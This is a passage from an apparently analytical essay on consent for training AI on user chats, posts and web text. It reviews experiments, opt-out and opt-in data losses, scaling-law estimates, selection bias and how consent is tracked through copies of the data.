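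The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of four groups in a two-by-two design. Two groups saw a "Data Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels, which summarised where the model came from, what data it used and how it protected privacy. The other two saw only a short text. In each pair, one group answered yes or no, while the other first used a dashboard to set limits on their donation.

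| Share who donated | Yes or no only | Dashboard first |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Nutrition label | 90.6% | 93.0% |

Of the 205 participants in the final sample, 188 (91.7%) agreed. Neither the label nor the dashboard made a statistically significant difference. Wildemann and Ambach conclude from an additional Bayesian analysis that neither had an effect, but this is too strong. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise, and the results are compatible with the dashboard having roughly halved the odds of donating or multiplied them by four. The label also didn't make people feel better informed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more effective explanation would change their decisions.

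The dashboard did make people feel more in control, raising the average from 4.35 to 4.84 on a six-point scale. The 102 people who saw it had to choose a setting for each of four questions:

| Question | Most common choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What to share | Full conversations | 73.5% |
| Permitted purpose | Academic research only | 67.6% |
| Where to store it | Swiss servers only | 47.1% |
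| How long to keep it | Until the research purpose is fulfilled | 59.8% |

Most people were willing to share their content but restricted how it could be used. Two-thirds limited their data to academic research, a condition that a simple yes would have hidden. It is therefore misleading to cite the 91.7% as evidence that people would agree to let their data train a commercial chatbot.

The setting probably encouraged agreement. The researchers presented the project as non-commercial research that supported Swiss democracy, which may have made refusing feel antisocial. They recruited about half the sample through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts. Many participants also thought their questions about a ballot contained nothing personal. The donation was simulated and the researchers stored no chats, but participants learned this only at the end, so the choice should have seemed real.

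The contrast with the 7% in noyb's survey about Meta suggests that people care a great deal about who is asking and why, although the questions and samples differed too much for a direct comparison.

### How much detail to offer

People may want detailed control over their data without wanting the work it takes. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, asked seven heart patients aged 55 to 74 to try two versions of a consent form. One fitted on a single screen, while the other used several screens to match each type of data with each recipient. The patients were equally willing to share their data with either version and found both easy to use. In interviews, most preferred the detailed version, although some remarked on the time it took. They wanted finer control over sharing with insurers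 and policymakers than with doctors and researchers, whom they trusted more. Several wanted to be told at the start about any use of AI.

The study's seven volunteers, who already tracked their own health, can't represent chatbot users. Still, the study supports a sensible compromise in which everyone answers one simple question and those who want more control can open further settings.

Those settings could divide training by purpose or by category of data. Limits by purpose are easier to enforce, because the company decides what it does with the data. A user might allow training for the company's own chatbot but not the sale of her chats to others. To respect a limit by category, such as "everything except my health", the company would have to search her chats for health information, and it would sometimes miss some. A button that keeps a single chat out of training would be as easy to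 understand as a delete button, and it would avoid this problem because the user would pick which chats to exclude.

### Browser signals

A person could also state her choice once, in her browser, which would send it to every service she visits. Solove mentions two earlier attempts at this, P3P and Do Not Track. Both failed, Do Not Track partly because neither the United States nor the EU legally enforced it. California now gives legal force to a successor, Global Privacy Control.

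Automated signals suit refusal much better than agreement. Solove notes that refusing everything is easy to automate, but that weighing risks and benefits depends on the situation. Consent to all AI training through a browser setting couldn't be specific or informed, since the user wouldn't know which companies would rely on it. A setting that refuses all training could spare users from being asked, but it would have to cover chatbot apps as well as websites, and regulators would have to enforce it.

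### Bargaining as a group

Individuals can't negotiate with OpenAI or Google, but a group might be able to. Actors have had some success through their American union, SAG-AFTRA, which made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. The agreements let members opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin caution that it is unclear how well the agreements protect actors.

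Chatbot users have no union, but they could form a data trust, an organisation whose trustees manage data on its members' behalf. The trust could employ experts to read companies' policies, negotiate limits on how they use the data, and check that they keep to those limits. This would answer much of Solove's argument about expertise and scale. The trustees, rather than the company that wants the data, would also owe users the duty of loyalty.

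A data trust couldn't replace individual consent under the GDPR, because each member would still have to agree and be able to withdraw. It would also need bargaining power. When training is on by default, the company already has the chats, so the trust would have to persuade thousands of members to opt out before it had any influence. If companies had to get consent first, the trust could advise its members to withhold it until they were offered better terms.

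### Paying for data

Paying users would address the objection that companies profit from their conversations without compensating them. Researchers already pay for chats on a small scale. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their thoughts about them, recruited participants online, paid them more than the minimum wage, and obtained their consent on a separate screen before a session of about 20 minutes. Participants could leave at any time without penalty.

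Paying hundreds of millions of users for their everyday chats is harder. Pistilli and Trevelin note that compensation schemes haven't scaled to the datasets behind large models, where it is nearly impossible to isolate one person's contribution. A flat fee would avoid that calculation, but it might encourage people to produce worthless chats for money.

Payment also conflicts with the rule against penalties for refusing. If users who allow training get $5 off a $20 subscription, those who refuse pay $5 more. A small reward probably leaves people free to refuse, and Solove argues that respect for autonomy means letting people trade their data for a discount. But a large reward would put the most pressure on those with the least money. Solove also warns that a company that has paid for data may feel entitled to use it more aggressively. A modest payment could therefore accompany a well-designed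 choice if the limits on use stay the same. It couldn't cover other people's data, which users have no right to sell.

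## How much training data a consent rule would remove

If companies had to ask before training on user data, they would probably lose little of the text they use for pretraining, because most of it comes from the open web. They could lose most of the chats and posts they now collect by default. A rule that also required permission for web text might leave about 1% of that text, judging by how few pages carry an open licence today.

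In these estimates, permission means a copyright holder's agreement to copying, and consent means a person's agreement to the use of data about them. A newspaper can permit the copying of an article about a man's divorce, but it can't consent for him.

| Source | Who would have to agree | Can the developer ask them? | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, if owners can opt out | Nobody | Not needed | 92% to 96% |
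| Web text, if owners must opt in | Copyright holders | Large publishers, yes; millions of small sites, hardly | Around 1%, plus whatever owners agree to when asked |
| Social media posts | The account holder and anyone else the post identifies | Account holders only | Unknown |
| Chats and coding sessions | The user, and sometimes an employer or client | Users, at their next login | Unknown; surveys and experiments range from 7% to 92% of people |
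| Licensed collections | The publisher and, for personal data, the people in the articles | Publishers only | Nearly all, if the publisher's permission is enough |
| Synthetic data | Those behind the source text and the generating model | Rarely | None to nearly all, depending on the rule |

### Web text when owners can opt out

Most developers who respect robots.txt check it only when they crawl a site, so older copies of a page stay in their datasets after the owner opts out. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the stricter method they used for the Swiss model of that name. They listed the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text, and fetched the robots.txt files they could reach in January 2025. If a site barred AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of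 the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

That is a larger loss than one would expect from Lawenda's finding that only 1.3% of sites opt out. The reason is that sites with a lot of text opt out more often. Lawenda cites a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues that found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that contributed most text to AI datasets, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. The restricted share of text is also growing. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost no tokens in the main web datasets in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later.

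The Apertus team calls this step "consent", but a site with no robots.txt file stays in, so silence still counts as permission. The step also gives no say to the people the pages describe. The team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but a blog post that named a man and described his illness could pass through the filter unchanged.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models that differed only in their data. One model in each pair trained on an educational web dataset, and the other on the same dataset without the sites that had opted out. Because both trained on 100 billion tokens, the experiment tested the effect of losing those particular pages, not the effect of having less text.

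On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the filtered model averaged 42.8% and the unfiltered one 42.5%. The filtered model led only because of Winogrande, a test on which both models were close to guessing. On the other nine, the unfiltered model averaged 0.3 points higher. Both gaps are negligible. Also removing 1,158 news sites, about 4% of the tokens, hardly changed the average, probably because other sites republish news and report the same facts.

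Medicine was an exception. The researchers continued training a model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens, with and without medical sites that had opted out. The version trained with those sites scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and the filtered version scored 61.4%. In a separate comparison, the filtered model was also worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements designed to fool it. Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the same pattern.

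### Web text when owners must opt in

The closest thing to an opt-in on today's web is an open licence, such as Creative Commons, by which an author lets anyone reuse a work on certain terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for such licences in seven web crawls, which found 149 billion tokens of openly licensed text in eight languages before duplicates were removed. That is about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus.

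This comparison gives only an order of magnitude. More crawls would find more licensed pages, but many of the 149 billion tokens come from pages whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. The team excluded those from its data for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, along with Wikipedia, whose licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. Owners would presumably license more if developers asked them, but nobody knows how much.

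*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much depends on the way a rule treats sites with no known preference. The new version of the Swiss model was also trained on images, some of them from MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages. Excluding sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of that collection. Keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. Even that wouldn't have been an opt-in, since a site could be in the database without having agreed to anything.

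Developers who want only licensed text therefore have to look beyond ordinary web pages. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, patents and software. They trained two models named Comma on it. They had so little fresh text for the second that they repeated the first model's data mixture, using some sources up to 16 times.

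| Model | Rule for the data | Parameters | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Opt-outs respected | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 42.8%, against 42.5% without the filter |
| Apertus, smaller model | Opt-outs respected | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 56.9% on factual tests, against 53.2% for Llama 3.1 8B |
| Apertus, larger model | Opt-outs respected | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 58.9% on the same tests, against 66.7% for Llama 3.1 70B |
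| Apertus 1.5, smaller model | Opt-outs respected | 8 billion | About 4 trillion more | 70.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 83.7% for Qwen3.5 9B |
| Apertus 1.5, larger model | Opt-outs respected | 70 billion | About 2 trillion more | 76.5% on MMLU, against 90.5% for Gemma 4 31B |
| Comma, first model | Open licence or public domain | 7 billion | 1 trillion | Ahead of models of equal size and training on over half the tests |
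| Comma, second model | Open licence or public domain | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Competitive with models of equal size and training |

Only Fan and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the missing data. The others compare models that also differ in their other training data, languages and training methods. Gemma 4 31B easily outperforms the larger Apertus 1.5 model with less than half as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. More parameters usually make a model more capable, but the loss of a few per cent of web text is unlikely to be the main reason the larger Apertus model does worse. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model outperformed the three other fully open models in its class on the MMLU benchmark.

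The Comma models show that a developer can build a competent model from licensed text, at least by the standards of 2023 and 2024, when the models they were compared with came out. They don't show that licensed text would be enough to build a frontier model. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than the Comma models on most tests.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training identical small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on licensed text scored best on academic and scientific knowledge, but did clearly worse on everyday common sense than models trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that the licensed collection lacks relevant text, since it contains few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports sites.

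An open licence isn't consent to training either. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the rights holder may never have thought about AI. Their collection includes answers from Stack Exchange and logs, dating back to 2004, of a public chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Someone who discussed her job there allowed others to copy her words, but she didn't give specific, informed consent to the use of her personal data for training. And if a developer needed consent from everyone identified on a web page, it could keep little except pages that identify no living person, because it has no way to contact the people identified on the other pages.

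### Posts and a scaling law

A social network can ask the people who write its posts for consent, because they have accounts. It also has text that rivals lack. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl omits pages behind a login, including a lot of social media.

A scaling law gives a rough idea of what losing posts would cost. This is an equation that predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used the form

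*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The researchers estimated *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from experiments. Only the last term depends on the amount of data.

Suppose, for illustration, that posts make up 10% of a pool of 10 trillion tokens, and that 10% of their writers agree to training. If those writers post as much as everyone else, the company keeps 9 trillion tokens of other text and 0.1 trillion tokens of posts, or 9.1 trillion in all. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.28, so the data term is multiplied by (10/9.1)^0.28, an increase of about 2.7%. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the equation and obtained a *b* of about 0.366, which makes the increase 3.5%.

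| Share of posters who agree | Tokens left | Increase in the data term, *b* = 0.28 | Increase in the data term, *b* = 0.366 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 trillion | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.1 trillion | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| None | 9.0 trillion | 3.0% | 3.9% |

The data term is a small part of the loss. With the 2022 estimates, the total loss of a model with 70 billion parameters would rise by only about 0.1% if 10% of posters agreed. But if an opt-in rule covered the whole web and left 1% of the pool, the data term would be 3.6 times as large at *b* = 0.28, although a developer could offset some of that increase by repeating text or generating more.

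The equation's main weakness here is that it assumes every token is equally useful. It also assumes that the developer would otherwise have trained on the whole pool, but a company with more text than it can afford to process could replace the missing posts with other text.

The loss could be more serious in smaller languages. If posts made up half of the available text in a language and 10% of posters agreed, 55% of the text would remain, and the data term for a model trained only on that language would rise by 18%. Developers can reduce this effect by adding text in related languages, as the GPT-NL team did when it supplemented its Dutch text with German and Danish.

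### Do European models need European posts?

Meta's argument is about the content of posts rather than their number. It says its models need them to learn Europe's dialects, "hyper-local knowledge" and how different countries use humour and sarcasm. It had made the argument more strongly in 2024, when a Meta policy director wrote that without such posts, models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics", according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*.

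Apertus allows a partial test of the claim about local knowledge, because its developers trained it on openly available data and had no private supply of Facebook posts. They wrote a set of questions about Switzerland in English and the country's four national languages. The smaller Apertus model scored 62.1%, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 58.5%, but the larger one scored 60.2%, behind Llama 3.1 70B at 68.6%.

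The 2026 results are also mixed. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model trailed Qwen3.5 9B by 13 points on MMLU but by only three on the Swiss test. This suggests a developer can teach a model a good deal about a region from public web pages in the region's languages. But Gemma 4 31B scored eight points higher than the larger Apertus 1.5 model on the Swiss test, and outsiders don't know which training text contributed to its higher score.

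These tests measure factual knowledge, so they can't show whether a model understands a sarcastic comment in Viennese dialect. Meta's argument is strongest for this kind of language, which people use far more often with friends than in newspapers or on government websites. Meta could test the argument by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes European posts, as Fan and colleagues did with opted-out websites, but its announcement includes no such comparison.

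If posts turn out to be valuable, that is a reason to ask users for permission to train on them. A user who wants a chatbot to understand her dialect, for example, has a reason to agree.

### Chats and coding sessions

Chatbot companies have so many users that even a low rate of agreement would give them plenty of chats. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Seven percent of German users told Gallup that they wanted Meta to train on their data, and the same share of OpenAI's weekly users would be 84 million people. If 92% agreed, as in the Swiss experiment with donated chats, it would be 1.1 billion, though neither figure is a forecast for ChatGPT.

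Xu and colleagues included about 3 billion tokens of example instructions and answers in the last main stage of Apertus 1.5's pretraining. The 84 million people could supply as many tokens if each contributed 36, or about two sentences. Their chats wouldn't be as carefully selected, but a company would have plenty of them.

It is harder to say what chats add. Companies mention local references and better coding. Chats can also show a developer what people ask in private and how they rephrase a question after a bad answer. But outsiders can't tell from this how much worse a chatbot would be without chats.

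The most concrete evidence comes from GitHub, which measurably improved Copilot by training on data from the employees of a single company, Microsoft. This weakens the case for including everyone by default, although GitHub presumably expects data from a more varied group to help more.

In coding sessions, the user may not own the code. A freelancer who turns training on could expose a client's unreleased product. GitHub can ask for her consent at her next login, but it can't easily ask for the client's, so a careful rule would let her consent only for code she has the right to share.

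Openly licensed software is a good substitute for users' finished programs. The first Comma model beat its rivals on coding tests by a wide margin, and the GPT-NL corpus contains 232 billion tokens of code under four common types of permissive licence. But this code doesn't include a record of which AI suggestions programmers accepted, edited or rejected.

### Who says yes

With tens of millions of willing users, the main risk is selection bias, where the people who agree differ from those who refuse in ways that affect the model. In the Gallup survey, 10% of men and 4% of women wanted Meta to use their data. If a service has equal numbers of men and women and they agree at those rates, 71% of the people in its training data will be men.

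Different consent rules bias web data in different ways. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that had opted out, the share of news and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose, because professional publishers are more likely to opt out. Kandpal and colleagues' models had the opposite bias and covered everyday life poorly, because governments, courts and universities publish openly, while someone who writes about gardening rarely attaches a licence.

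Opt-outs may also lower the average quality of the remaining data. In 2026 research cited by Lawenda, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that respects every opt-out and does nothing else will therefore collect a higher proportion of misinformation.

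The effect of a consent rule also varies by language. Honouring opt-outs removed twice as large a share of Apertus's English text as of its non-English text, so an opt-out slightly favours other languages. An opt-in that relied on existing licences would favour English, which accounts for 59% of the tokens in the openly licensed pages that van Oort and colleagues describe, while Dutch accounts for less than 2%.

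For chats, the biggest concern is probably that refusals would vary by topic. People who ask about recipes have little reason to refuse, while a woman who asks whether she can drink wine with her antidepressant has a good one. If people like her mostly refuse, the company will have fewer examples of how worried patients phrase their questions, and its chatbot may serve them worse. Fan and colleagues' medical result gives some reason to worry about this, but it concerned data missing from publishers rather than from patients.

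Age could have a similar effect. If most users over 70 refused, the training data would contain fewer questions about pensions, hearing aids and bereavement, and fewer written the way older people write. The available evidence doesn't show which age groups would refuse most often.

A company could give more weight to chats from groups that rarely agree to training, but only up to a point, because a model is more likely to memorise text it sees many times. A better remedy is to recruit people from those groups, explain the purpose and pay them, as ThoughtTrace did on a small scale.

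Default-on training also produces a biased sample, so selection bias is a weaker argument for defaults than it might seem. The sample leaves out business customers and people who know enough to find the setting and turn it off. It also misses the sensitive details and questions that some users withhold because they don't trust the company.

### Licensed collections and synthetic data

A rule about copyright would remove almost nothing from licensed collections, because their developers already have permission. For example, the Dutch government page *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (Digital Government, 2026) describes the language model GPT-NL as trained exclusively on data with explicit permission. TNO, the research organisation that leads the project, announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that publishers would supply archives from more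 than 30 news titles. TNO expected the archives to double the model's high-quality Dutch data.

"Explicit permission" is a slight overstatement. Van Oort and colleagues report that the public part of the data includes works at least 100 years old, which need no permission, and pages under general licences that don't mention AI. But the project also sought written consent from copyright holders. Rather than treat silence as agreement, as default opt-in does, the team rejected material whose legal status was unclear because it assumed that much of it wasn't intended for training.

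A publisher's permission doesn't cover the people in its articles, such as a man whose divorce was reported in the newspaper. Requiring consent from everyone mentioned would make most news archives unusable for training, and probably for much historical research. It is more reasonable for developers to remove private people's details where they can. When van Oort and colleagues turned entries from the database Wikidata into Dutch sentences, they left out personal data on individuals without a Wikipedia page.

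Synthetic data does not avoid the consent problem, because the language model that generates it was trained on text people wrote. Kandpal and colleagues therefore excluded anything a language model had generated. Van Oort and colleagues allowed machine translations and rewritten facts if they could trace the source, but not text that a model had generated from its training alone.

Even the second rule leaves a gap. The GPT-NL team used Microsoft's Phi-4 model to rephrase its Wikidata sentences, relying partly on the model's open licence. That licence lets others use the model, but it doesn't show that the people whose writing trained Phi-4 had agreed. If a consent rule also covered the training data of the model that generated a text, almost no synthetic text would qualify. If it covered only the immediate source, a company could have a model paraphrase chats whose users had refused training,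 then train on the paraphrases. A workable rule would at least have to forbid that.

### Tracking consent through copies and mixtures

Consent is hard to track once other people have copied a text. Fan and colleagues found that 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with *New York Times* pages. After they removed sites that had opted out, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

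Licence labels can be wrong in similar ways. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work republishes it under an open licence. They checked the thousand largest sites in their licensed web text by hand and rejected several popular datasets, including a collection of video transcripts called YouTube Commons. Van Oort and colleagues translated transcripts from that collection for GPT-NL. Both teams were trying to be careful but disagreed about whether its licence labels were reliable.

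Training data can also be subject to the terms of the earlier works and tools used to make it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers used a translated set of instructions. The translation's page gives one licence, but the English original carries another that forbids commercial use. The developers also used text that two companies' software had extracted from scanned pages, and the terms for that software restrict training on its output. They wrote to both companies for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October 2026.

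Sometimes the information needed to respect an opt-out no longer exists. Xu and colleagues found that some image datasets record only the address of the hosting service, not the page where the picture appeared. They couldn't tell whose opt-out applied, so they noted the problem and didn't filter those images by site.

Keeping track of training data is difficult even without questions of consent. Xu and colleagues had to discard and restart an early training run partly because their text was scattered across personal folders with no central list. The run had left out most of the good English web text, mathematics and code without the team noticing at first. A team would need much better records than these to find one person's chats.

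User data is easier to track than web text at the start, because the company can attach the user's consent choice to a chat before anyone copies it. The company then has to keep that record through every later step, including in synthetic examples that a model generates from the chat. If it loses the record, it may have to retrain the model to honour a withdrawal, which would cost much more than keeping the record.

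Under default-on training, users and website owners do much of this work by finding settings, reading announcements and updating robots.txt files. A consent rule would shift that work to developers, and for web text the burden could be heavy. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote pretraining data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. GPT-NL has a public budget of €13.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, and few start-ups could count on similar support.

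Shared datasets can spread the cost of checking licences. Other developers can reuse the checks Kandpal and colleagues have made, though somebody has to keep checking because owners change their minds. A consent rule limited to user data would spare start-ups most of these costs, since they have few users to ask. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would pay the most because they hold the most chats and posts. They already run the login systems they would need to ask for consent.
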